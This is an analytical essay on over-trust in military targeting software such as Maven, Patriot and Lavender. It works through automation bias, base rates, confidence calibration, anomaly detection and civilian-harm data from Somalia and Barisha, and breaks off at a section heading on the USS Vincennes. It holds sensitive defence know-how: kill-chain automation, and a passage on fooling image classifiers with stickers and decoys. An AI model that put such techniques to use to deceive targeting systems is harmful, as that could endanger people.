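# Over-trust in military robots: judging targets and answering for mistakes

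## Military robots, targeting and the meaning of over-trust

Military robots are machines that take over part of the work of fighting. They watch an area, pick out objects, steer a weapon or, in some cases, choose what to hit. Over-trust means relying on such a machine more than its reliability in the situation warrants. A crew over-trusts a missile battery if they let it fire on its own only because it has always been right before. An analyst who approves a strike because software put a vehicle at the top of a list may be making the same mistake. The subject includes software that only advises as well as weapons that act alone, because a person who approves whatever the software proposes adds little judgement of their own. For years the international debate dealt mainly with machines that fire by themselves.

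### Who or what chooses the target

A person does nearly all the work of operating a remotely operated weapon. Ukrainian pilots, for example, look for vehicles over a video link, decide whether to attack and steer small attack drones into them. A decision-support system, such as the American Maven Smart System, is software that detects, ranks or recommends targets, while a person decides whether to attack.

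An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Sometimes an operator watches it and can stop it. The American Patriot air-defence system can work this way. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) explains that the operator must engage each target in manual mode, while the system does so by itself in "auto-fire" mode. Other autonomous weapons choose their targets after launch, with nobody supervising. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives the Israeli Harpy as an example already in service. It homes in on radar emissions, and the people who launch it do not pick the particular radar it will hit. Autonomous weapons do not need artificial intelligence, and some writers count landmines among them.

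In practice, a system can move between categories. A Patriot changes category when its crew changes the mode. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a "last mile" module that takes over aiming when jamming cuts the link, so a remotely operated drone finishes its flight without its pilot. Decision-support systems can also change category. Palantir, the company behind Maven, told the defence publisher Janes about a set-up in which a person approves a target and the software connects everything from sensor to weapon. In one example, Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, the pilot had only to release the missile. That is the company's own account of its product, but it fits Blanchard and Bruun's conclusion that the category depends on how a force configures and commands a system, as well as on what the system is.

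Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in how a mistake can lead to a death. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something intervenes, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person believes its output and acts on it. Software that only advises is safer only because of this extra step, and over-trust can remove that advantage.

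### The steps of an attack

Armed forces divide targeting into steps in different ways. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* lists find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases, starting earlier, with the campaign's aims. Six plain steps are enough to show where a person uses judgement and where a machine can act.

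| Step | What has to happen | Where a machine can act |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Somebody notices an object or person of interest | Software scans video, radar or intercepted messages and marks candidates |
| Identify | Staff settle what the object is, or who the person is | A classifier attaches a label such as "truck" or "launcher"; Israel's Lavender system gives people a risk score |
| Verify | Staff confirm that it is a valid target at that moment and look for civilians nearby | Software retrieves earlier footage, maps of protected sites and reports about civilians |
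| Approve | A person with authority decides to attack | Software ranks targets and proposes a weapon for each |
| Strike | A weapon reaches the target | Software sends coordinates to an aircraft or guides the weapon; an autonomous weapon makes the final selection |
| Assess | Staff work out what the weapon hit and whom it harmed | Software compares images from before and after |

An autonomous weapon shortens the middle of this sequence. People approve a type of target, an area and a length of time in advance, and the weapon applies that general decision to whatever it encounters. A decision-support system leaves the particular decision to a person, but it can shape nearly everything that person sees before deciding.

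Mistakes also pass from one step to the next. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, describes military AI as a chain of algorithms, each with its own flaws and feeding the next. A doubtful label at the "find" step can reach the approving officer as an ordinary entry on a target list, with no sign that it was doubtful.

### The Maven Smart System

Maven is the US military's main targeting software and grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. It puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on a single map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, image-recognition models search live video for potential targets, and a yellow box appears around each one. In the same program, the user selects a box, compares the available aircraft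 or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Analysts can check the labels, and language models answer typed questions and suggest courses of action. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official interviewed for Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). CSIS relies partly on public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents, which are better evidence of how the program should work than of how a busy headquarters uses it.

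### Why armed forces want these machines

According to the Ukrainian ministry, a manual fire mission could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer from the moment an observer saw the target to the first shot. In that time, a targeted gun crew can pack up and leave. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, similarly says in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that AI tools turn work that took hours, sometimes days, into seconds. He also says that people will always make the final decision to shoot.

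A separate problem is that drones and satellites collect more imagery than analysts can review. CSIS recounts that American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded video that nobody ever reviewed. Unwatched footage doesn't help protect civilians, because analysts miss the family in a courtyard as well as the launcher next door. An executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 3 per cent of their time on analysis and the rest on assembling the data.

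Military AI also reduces the number of people needed. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 staff using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. Exercises are a lenient test, however, because mislabeling a target in one doesn't kill anyone. Autonomous weapons can operate where jamming cuts the radio link or where commanders would rather not send soldiers.

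The largest target counts in this debate come from the 2026 war in Iran. US officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Harper reports an official's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes, day and night, though many teams work in parallel. These figures count strikes and don't show how many of the targets were what the staff believed them to be. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that where people and machines depend on each other but work at different speeds, the technology may drive the decision it should serve.

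The remaining argument is that machines might spare civilians by making fewer mistakes than frightened or exhausted people. This is plausible in some cases. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches news reports, aid workers' documents, social media posts and other unstructured material for signs of civilians. People can't read all of this material fast enough to keep up with targeting.

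Evidence from the field is thinner and less encouraging. For *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) worked with Airwars, which records civilian harm, and found no evidence that Maven had reduced it. In Somalia, Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017, then 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5. These figures cast doubt on the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but they cannot show that it caused the rise. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of the country an "area of active hostilities", where strikes had previously needed near certainty, and the Pentagon rarely discloses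 which strikes used AI.

### Over-trust and its opposites

How much trust is too much depends on the conditions in which a machine is used. A detector might find armoured vehicles well in open desert at noon but badly in a town at dusk. An operator who gives its labels the same weight in both places over-trusts it in the town. Trust is calibrated when reliance on the machine rises and falls with its reliability.

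Over-trust and error can therefore occur separately. An operator may check a label as carefully as the situation allows and still be wrong. If she accepts a correct label without checking it, she has over-trusted the machine even though nobody is hurt, so the habit is hard to notice while things are going well.

People can come to over-trust a machine through automation bias and complacency. Khlaaf describes automation bias as being prone to accept an algorithm's recommendation without corroborating it. Complacency is a decline in attention, as when an operator looks at the raw video less often after weeks without a fault. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, perhaps because it was wrong last week. Telling operators to distrust the machine doesn't solve the problem, because algorithm aversion can also kill people. A crew may ignore a correct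 warning of an incoming missile, or a targeting team may ignore a correct notice that a building is a school.

Automation bias takes two forms: errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. Both could occur in a single hypothetical strike. At dusk, a pickup truck carrying an irrigation pipe drives towards a military base. The software labels the pipe a rocket launcher and draws a box around the truck. A second camera clearly shows the pipe, but the operator does not open that feed and approves the attack, which is an error of commission. Two people are also walking along a wall beside the road. The operator would have spotted them on an unmarked screen, but because the software has drawn no box around them, she assumes nobody is there, which is an error of omission. A prompt asking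 her to confirm the launcher might have led her to notice the pipe, but it would not have helped her notice the people.

In a real case, an outsider can seldom diagnose over-trust so clearly. Shabibi reports that during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in judging it a threat. Without knowing what the commander saw and checked, nobody can say whether over-trust in the software contributed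 to that mistake.

With an autonomous weapon, the reliance comes earlier, when someone decides to activate it at a certain place for a certain time. Wood and colleagues argue that the problems of weapons with narrow autonomy mostly reduce to reliability and predictability, and that handing over one's judgement is more of a worry with decision support. That seems too neat, because somebody has to judge whether the weapon is reliable enough for the task, and can judge too generously. Their own example shows how this could happen. Developers trained the targeting algorithm of the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is less than ten hours of film at cinema speed, though the number of frames sounds large.

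### False positives and missed threats

A machine produces a false positive when it labels something as a target that isn't one, and a miss when it fails to identify a real threat. Misses are common even in systems that their owners praise. The Ukrainian ministry states that its Avengers platform identifies 70 per cent of enemy military equipment in real time, which leaves 30 per cent for someone else to notice. The ministry gives no figure for false positives.

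A test report may count a false positive and a miss as one error each, but they are not morally equal. A force that acts on a false positive does the killing itself. The victim may have done nothing to become liable to attack, and discovering the mistake later cannot undo the death. After a miss, any harm comes from the enemy, and a sentry or another sensor may still prevent it. That harm also often falls on soldiers, who accept some risk as part of their work. The law also favours caution, since it requires attackers to do everything feasible to confirm a target before they strike.

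This does not always favour holding fire. If the missed object is a missile heading for a hospital, hesitation may lead to far more deaths than wasting an interceptor would. Commanders also have duties to their own soldiers. Some moral philosophers deny that killing is worse in itself than letting die, and would simply compare how many people die either way. Even for air defence, the answer depends on what else is in the sky, because mistakenly firing at a flock of birds wastes a missile, while shooting down an airliner kills everyone on board.

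Let *p* be the probability that the object is a valid target, *F* the harm of striking something that is not, and *M* the harm of letting a real threat go. Attacking has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F* and holding fire has an expected harm of *pM*, so attacking is the better choice only when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). Someone who thinks a wrongful killing is nine times as bad as a missed threat should want more than 90 per cent certainty before an attack. If the missed threat is nine times as bad, as it might be with an incoming missile over empty sea, anything above 10 per cent is enough.

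Nobody can measure *F* and *M* on one scale, and a commander may not legally attack a probable civilian just because missing a real threat would do great harm. The formula is still useful because it draws attention to a decision that is easy to overlook. Whoever sets a detector's sensitivity decides how many false positives to accept for each threat caught, perhaps long before the operator sits down. The formula also leaves out the option of looking again. One more pass of the drone might have shown whether the object was a pipe or a launcher, but another pass takes minutes, and people who make the military case for speed want to cut that time.

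## What a machine's detection is worth

The choice between attacking and holding fire depends on *p*, the probability that the object is a valid target. A detector supplies a label, usually with a score, rather than *p* itself. The worth of both the label and the score depends on how often the detector makes mistakes and how common valid targets are in the area it covers.

### Why most flags can be wrong

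A detector's detection rate is the share of valid targets it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of everything else it flags. An officer deciding about one flagged truck needs another number, the precision, which is the share of flags that are right. Testers can measure both rates on a range, but they can't work out the precision until they also know the base rate, the share of valid targets among everything the system will look at.

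Suppose a system watches 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are valid targets. It detects 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles. The operator then sees 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flags are right. Even if better engineering cut the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, only 90 of 189 flags would be right, or about 48 per cent.

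| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

Someone who wants to be 90 per cent sure before an attack would need either a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a fiftieth of the original, or evidence besides the machine's flag.

An accuracy figure can hide all of this. With false alarms at 5 per cent, the system labels 9,495 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so its makers could truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate. Software that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate. Any single error rate, including the 10 per cent that journalists have reported for Israel's Lavender system, means little without knowing what it is a percentage of.

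If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, the precision is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The rule is easier to use as odds: a flag multiplies the odds that an object is a target by *d*/*f*. In the example, *d*/*f* is 0.9/0.05, or 18, so a flag raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15 per cent. In a column where half the vehicles are valid targets, the same flag raises the odds from 1 to 1 to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent. A crew that learned to rely on the detector at the front would over-trust it badly on a road full of farm traffic, even if the software performed equally well in both places.

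Nobody knows the exact base rate on a real road. A unit can instead estimate how often its flags are right by closely checking a random sample of them, including those that never led to a strike. It can also raise the base rate by using other intelligence to choose where to look. But if an informant's report is the reason for watching a road, the report has already raised the odds that a flag there is right, and an analyst who later cites it as confirmation of the flag counts it twice.

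A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose another sensor with the same error rates examines the 585 flagged vehicles. It confirms 81 of the 90 targets and about 25 of the 495 others, so about 77 per cent of the vehicles that both sensors flag are valid targets. It also misses nine targets that the first sensor found. But this calculation fails if both sensors make the same mistakes. When a pipe on a truck looks like a launcher from above, another algorithm working from the same picture will probably repeat the error, and so may a tired analyst who sees the picture with a box already drawn around the truck.

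### Thresholds and confidence scores

An image classifier typically gives each object a number between 0 and 1 for each label, and the system draws a box only when the number passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real targets. Among 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them targets, a hypothetical detector on a strict setting might find 60 targets and wrongly flag 20 other vehicles, so its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 75 per cent. The same software on a loose setting might find 95 targets and wrongly flag 990 other vehicles, lowering its precision to 9 per cent. A seller could truthfully advertise the 95 per cent detection rate and the 75 per cent precision without disclosing that they come from different settings.

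The right detection threshold depends on what happens after the machine flags something. An alarm that sends a crew into a shelter can have a low threshold, because a false alarm only means a few minutes underground. If a flag puts a vehicle on a strike list, the threshold has to be much higher, or the people who review the flags need the time and the means to reject most of them. An operator who doesn't know the threshold, or doesn't know that someone recently changed it, can't tell how much to trust a flag.

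The confidence score attached to a detection box looks like a probability. The network usually computes a raw value for each label it knows, then rescales the values so that they add up to 1. Training rewards a high value for the correct label. Even when a network has learned its training images almost perfectly, training still favors 0.99 over 0.9, and the network may also produce 0.99 for new images on which it is often wrong. The rescaling also forces a choice among the known labels. If they are "car", "tank" and "launcher", the values for an irrigation pipe still add up to 1, and one of them may be high. This is one reason why inputs unlike the training data cause so much trouble.

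Engineers call scores calibrated when they match results, so that about 90 of every 100 objects scored at 0.9 are labelled correctly. They can test for this by grouping detections by score and counting how many in each group are right. They can often correct a mismatch by rescaling the scores using fresh data. Even then, the match holds only for conditions like those of the test. Suppose half the vehicles in the test were targets and a score of 0.9 was right nine times in ten. The odds started at 1 to 1 and ended at 9 to 1, so that score multiplies the odds by nine. On a road where one vehicle in 100 is a target, the odds start at 1 to 99 and end at 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 per cent, though the screen would still display 0.9.

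An experimental US Air Force targeting algorithm was right only 25 per cent of the time, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson, the official who described the exercise, said he was more worried that it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", and he blamed the use of the wrong training data. It is unclear from his wording whether 90 per cent was the typical confidence score or the share of cases with a high score. Either way, an operator who took the scores at face value would have trusted the software far too much.

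Uncalibrated scores can still help an analyst decide what to look at first. If vehicles with higher scores are more often real targets, an analyst short of time should start with them. Using the score as *p* in a decision to attack requires much more evidence, which has to come from the place and season in which the system is working.

### Why test results fall in the field

A test measures a detector's performance only on the test's images, and images in the field can differ. Snow covers a vehicle's outlines and changes its contrast with the ground. Crews hang nets and metal cages on their tanks, and new vehicle models appear that nobody has photographed from above. A force may also move the software to a drone that flies higher or carries a different camera, so that objects appear at unfamiliar sizes and angles. Any of these changes can lower the detection rate, raise the false-alarm rate,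 or both. An enemy can also learn what the detector flags and build decoys to match.

Maven's published figures show how widely detection accuracy can vary, though they are old and come from different tests. Defense One's report of December 2017, which the blog Deep Blue Horizon (2017) reproduces, covers the first trials in the Middle East, on video from a small ScanEagle drone. After a few days the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time. Just over a week into the trials, after several software updates, the figure was around 80 per cent. So engineers working alongside the users could improve the software considerably in a short time, but analysts who relied on it in the first days got the least accurate results.

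Detection accuracy was far lower in new terrain with uncertain conditions. For the first generation of models it was below 30 per cent, and at times below 10 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's account of *Project Maven*, a history of the programme by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, describes algorithms in Ukraine struggling with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021 and 2022 the programme cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, which suggests that few were good enough, or relevant enough, for that war.

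In the best-known comparison with people, from early 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, according to a Nordot article summarising Bloomberg's reporting. The article also gives a figure of 30 per cent for Maven in snow, which is second-hand and deserves some caution, though it fits what Manson's book describes. The comparison seems to cover only detection rates. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can work out how many of the objects Maven identified as tanks were tanks, or whether the soldiers did better on that measure too.

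Software with a lower success rate than the soldiers can still find more tanks, because analysts can't look at every image. If they have time for a tenth of the images and spot 84 per cent of the tanks in them, they find about 8 tanks in every 100, while software that scans all the images and spots 60 per cent finds 60. The software is then a good way of deciding where people should look, but the same figures count against using its label in place of their own look at the image.

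Accuracy figures for the current version of Maven do not appear to be public, and the newer figures measure volume. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before its builders added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. She added that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up. If one nomination in 20 were wrong, staff would have 250 mistakes a day to catch instead of 50. She told NPR (2026) that she had heard the military could limit such systems' errors rather well, and that her reply was that this needs continual testing. An analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) found only limited work, inside or outside the Pentagon, on identifying and reducing the errors that appear when AI is introduced into war.

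Even if a machine identified objects very accurately, a correct label wouldn't make something a valid target. *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (OODA Loop, 2024) describes a 2020 test at Fort Liberty in North Carolina in which Maven picked out a tank from satellite images, soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The tank was decommissioned and used for target practice. On a battlefield, a burnt-out tank may get the same correct label. The use of a building can also change. The school in Minab, Iran, that a missile struck in February 2026 had once stood inside a military compound, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

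### Somalia before and after Maven

Another way to judge the machine is to count the people killed in strikes instead of relying on test scores. An analysis published by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026 attempts this for Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) follows Manson in dating Maven's arrival at Baledogle, an air base that housed US special forces, to December 2017. Somalia should have suited the software, since its developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. Mistakes there also had milder consequences for the programme. Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

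Airwars compares the two years before that date with the two years after. It counts both strikes the US has declared and strikes other sources attribute to it, and uses the minimum number of civilian deaths. Bot Mutiny also gives the share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians, which was about one in seven before Maven and more than one in five afterwards.

Most of the rise in civilian deaths, from 25 to 79, goes with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the rise. The remaining third reflects more deaths per strike. One-seventh of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians (about nine strikes), compared with one-fifth of the later ones (about 31). With so few harmful strikes in the earlier period, a difference of this size could easily be chance.

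The rise in strikes is consistent with Maven working as intended, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster, but the rise began before Maven arrived. Amnesty International's figures, reported in the Mail & Guardian, show 14 American air strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018. President Trump reportedly loosened the rules for parts of Somalia in March 2017, according to The Intercept (2020). That year's changes also lowered the threshold for drone strikes and let less senior commanders authorise them, according to Oladipo (2026) in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*. Any of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without Maven. The "before" period also mixes old and new rules, because its last nine months fall under the new ones.

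The counts are also in dispute. For the whole campaign since 2007, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists between 91 and 167 civilian deaths, of which the US military had confirmed five. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* raises the concern that Airwars' broad criteria attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. That criticism concerns 2023, well after the period discussed here, but any change in how readily sources blame the US would distort a before-and-after comparison.

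Individual cases don't settle the matter either. According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), the Pentagon acknowledged in an investigation that a 2018 strike in Somalia killed a woman and a child. Those deaths fall in the "after" period whether or not anyone used Maven for the strike. The number of strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified. A fair test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but outsiders seldom know which strikes used it.

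Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm. Maven may have made strikes more dangerous, had no effect on them, or even prevented some of the deaths that looser rules would otherwise have caused. The comparison can't show which of these happened, so it gives a commander no reason to trust Maven more and no basis for saying precisely how much less to trust it.

### Barisha and the claim of greater precision

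Maven's part in the 2019 strike at Barisha is public only because Manson's book disclosed it in 2026. The strike hit Barakat and his two friends about 300 metres from the compound that American forces were raiding. Shabibi reports that most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. This may explain why the human observers missed the vehicle. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* records between five and nine civilians reported killed in the raid as a whole.

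On a test of vehicle detection, Barisha would count as a success for Maven and a miss for the human observers. If Barakat's disputed account is right, missing the vehicle would have saved two lives. A higher detection rate gives staff more objects to judge but doesn't help them judge those objects. At Barisha, they needed to judge how likely it was that a vehicle driving near the raid carried fighters.

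Supporters of machine-aided targeting say that it is more precise, which can mean that a missile lands where its crew aimed it or that most of a detector's flags are right. A strike can be precise in both senses and still kill a family. Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism backed a study of 884 American and coalition air operations between 2007 and May 2025, which found that night attacks caused the largest share of civilian casualties. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, explains in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia Caused Over 3,300 Civilian* that forces may find a suspect more easily at home at night, when children and other relatives may be there too. In such cases, the conditions that make identification more reliable also put more bystanders within reach of the blast.

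Software could plausibly prevent some of these deaths. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) uses a review of thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify how they happened and define problems that AI could address. In one incident, a pilot mistook the location of civilians and friendly forces for that of a reported threat and attacked it. A program that compared the reported position with the aircraft's aim point might have caught the error. That a well-designed tool could prevent such errors doesn't show that the tools in service do. In response to questions from Airwars and The Intercept, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the reply, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, contains no figures.

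The American strikes of February 2024 in Iraq come closer to usable evidence. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said publicly that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets, which Airwars describes as the first such American statement about individual strikes. Up to three civilians reportedly died. The Pentagon later admitted one death, and Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. One death in one set of strikes isn't enough to calculate an error rate. Investigators would also need to know how many of that night's targets Maven flagged, how many of its flags the staff rejected, and what was at each location when the weapons arrived.

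## Telling an anomaly from a threat

The vehicle Maven picked out at Barisha was unusual, because few people drive past a commando raid, but that didn't make it dangerous. Engineers and soldiers use "anomaly" for anything that departs from an expected pattern, including odd behaviour, unfamiliar objects and bad data.

Suppose a drone is watching a country road at three in the morning. A pickup drives along it without lights, which nobody has done there for a month. This is unusual behaviour, and an analyst must find out what is happening in the area to explain it. An olive harvester follows the pickup. No olive harvester appears in the images used to train the drone's classifier, so this one is an out-of-distribution input, but anyone who knows farm machinery could identify it at a glance. Then the map shows the pickup jumping two kilometres in a second. No truck can do that, so the data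 contain a fault or a contradiction, perhaps because two sensors' clocks are out of sync, and somebody should check the equipment.

None of this is in itself evidence of hostility. But if the screen marks it all with the same amber symbol, the operator can't tell which check to make and may mistake a clock error for evasive driving.

### How a machine learns what is normal

An anomaly detector needs no examples of enemies, which makes it attractive where attacks are rare. Engineers give it records of ordinary activity, and it calculates what is typical. The simplest version stores an average and a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) for each thing it measures. If vehicles on a road average 50 km/h with a standard deviation of 10, a truck doing 20 km/h is three standard deviations below average. With several measurements, the detector can square these deviations and add them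 up:

*d*² = ((*x*₁ − *μ*₁)/*σ*₁)² + ((*x*₂ − *μ*₂)/*σ*₂)² + …

Here *x* is the measured value, *μ* the average and *σ* the standard deviation. If the truck's number of stops is also two standard deviations above average, its score is 9 + 4, or 13.

This score misses odd combinations. Crowds gather outside a bakery every day, and somebody walks past it at three every morning, but a crowd at three in the morning would be strange. Better detectors account for how measurements vary together, or compare a new record with the most similar old ones. Others use a network that has learned to compress and rebuild ordinary records, and treat a badly rebuilt record as unusual. Each method produces a number for how far the new record is from the old ones, which doesn't measure anyone's intent.

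Somebody then has to choose the score that triggers an alert. A common method is to set it so that the most unusual 1 per cent of the training records would have triggered one. On a road with 20,000 vehicle movements a day, that produces about 200 alerts a day, even when no fighter uses it.

War also changes what harmless people do. Families leave at night in overloaded cars. They carry fuel and mattresses, sleep in schools, switch off their phones and stop in odd places to find a signal. Most of this scores as highly unusual when measured against a peacetime record.

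An anomaly alert multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter, but war can shrink the multiplier. Suppose one fighter in ten drives without lights, and in peacetime only one civilian in 1,000 does. An alert for driving without lights then multiplies the odds by 100. If civilians learn that headlights attract drones and one in 20 switches them off, the multiplier falls to two, even though the detector still gives a truck without lights the same score.

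Engineers can retrain the detector on data from recent weeks so that it stops flagging displaced families, but it may also learn to treat fighters who move among them as ordinary. An enemy who knows about the detector can also avoid being flagged by keeping to ordinary routines. Like uncalibrated confidence scores, anomaly scores can help an analyst decide where to look next, but not who is dangerous.

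### Objects the classifier has never seen

A classifier that knows only "car", "tank" and "launcher" has to give the olive harvester one of those labels, as it would an irrigation pipe. The rescaling that turns its raw values *z* into scores follows the formula

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃))

Suppose the harvester's raw values are 1 for "car", 0.5 for "tank" and 4 for "launcher". The scores are then about 0.05, 0.03 and 0.93, and the screen shows a launcher at 93 per cent. If every raw value were 10 lower, the scores would be the same. A strong response to "launcher" can therefore look identical to a weak response to every label, because the score only compares the labels with one another and doesn't measure whether any of them fits.

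Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recover that missing information so that the system can abstain, giving no label and passing the object to a person. The simplest method is to abstain when the highest score is low, say below 0.7. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower top scores than familiar ones. This is only a tendency, and the system would still label the harvester, which scored 0.93. Another method uses the sum on the bottom line of the formula, before the division. That sum is about 59 for the original raw values and about 0.003 for the lower ones, so it separates two cases that have identical scores.

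Engineers can also detect anomalies by measuring how far a new image is from the training images. Before a network chooses a label, it turns the image into a long list of numbers, called features, that help it tell the labels apart. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, where training images of tanks tend to form one cluster and training images of cars another. The detector measures the distance from the new point to the nearest cluster, or to the nearest training examples, and abstains if it is too great. Engineers commonly set the cut-off so that 95 per cent of familiar images pass. The method fails when the features leave out whatever makes the object strange. If a network has learned to recognise launchers by a long tube on a truck bed, a truck carrying an irrigation pipe may fall in the middle of the launcher cluster.

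Tests on civilian image collections bear this out. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared many methods on the same images. No method was best on every test, and all were worse at catching unfamiliar objects that resembled familiar ones. Performance also fell when familiar objects appeared in altered conditions. On a battlefield, a detector with these faults could accept a new model of lorry as a launcher and flag a well-known tank because it has snow on it. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) tested models that estimate how probable an image is. Models trained on pictures of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to pictures of animals and vehicles. None of these tests used military footage, so they show how a novelty check can fail but not how often it would fail in a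 war.

An enemy can also try to deceive the classifier. An inflatable tank is designed to fall inside the tank cluster, so the better the decoy, the less likely a novelty check is to flag it. A heat sensor, or the absence of track marks on the ground, may be more useful for identifying it. Deceptive markings change the label the classifier gives a real object. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and the classifier identified it as a different sign in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes a model that labelled an apple an iPod after researchers stuck a note reading "iPod" on it. A person would notice the stickers and the note and disregard both.

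### What a novelty check leaves behind

Suppose a system looks at 1,000 objects, 100 of which are of types it has never seen. Without a novelty check, it mislabels all 100, because it can only choose labels from its list of known types. With a check that catches 80 of the unfamiliar objects and also flags 45 of the 900 familiar ones, it sends 125 objects to a person. It labels the other 875 itself, including 20 unfamiliar objects that it mislabels.

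The novelty check reduces the number of strange objects with false labels by four-fifths, which is a large improvement. It also requires 125 examinations, which take more than four hours at two minutes each, and 45 of them are of objects of types on the classifier's list. The 20 strange objects it misses are likely to be the worst ones. They passed because they look like something on the list, so they may have high scores, and the operator may check them less carefully because the novelty check did not flag them.

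Suppose the force moves to a new area where 400 of the 1,000 objects are unfamiliar, and the check performs equally well. It catches 320 of them and flags 30 of the 600 familiar ones, so the reviewers have 350 objects to examine, nearly three times as many as before. The number of unfamiliar objects with false labels rises from 20 to 80, or about one in eight of the objects the system labels without help. Both the workload and the remaining error are greatest when a unit has just arrived and knows the place least. If the reviewers can't keep up, a commander may be tempted to loosen the check, which shortens the queue by letting more unfamiliar objects through.

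### What Aegis showed the crew of the USS Vincennes

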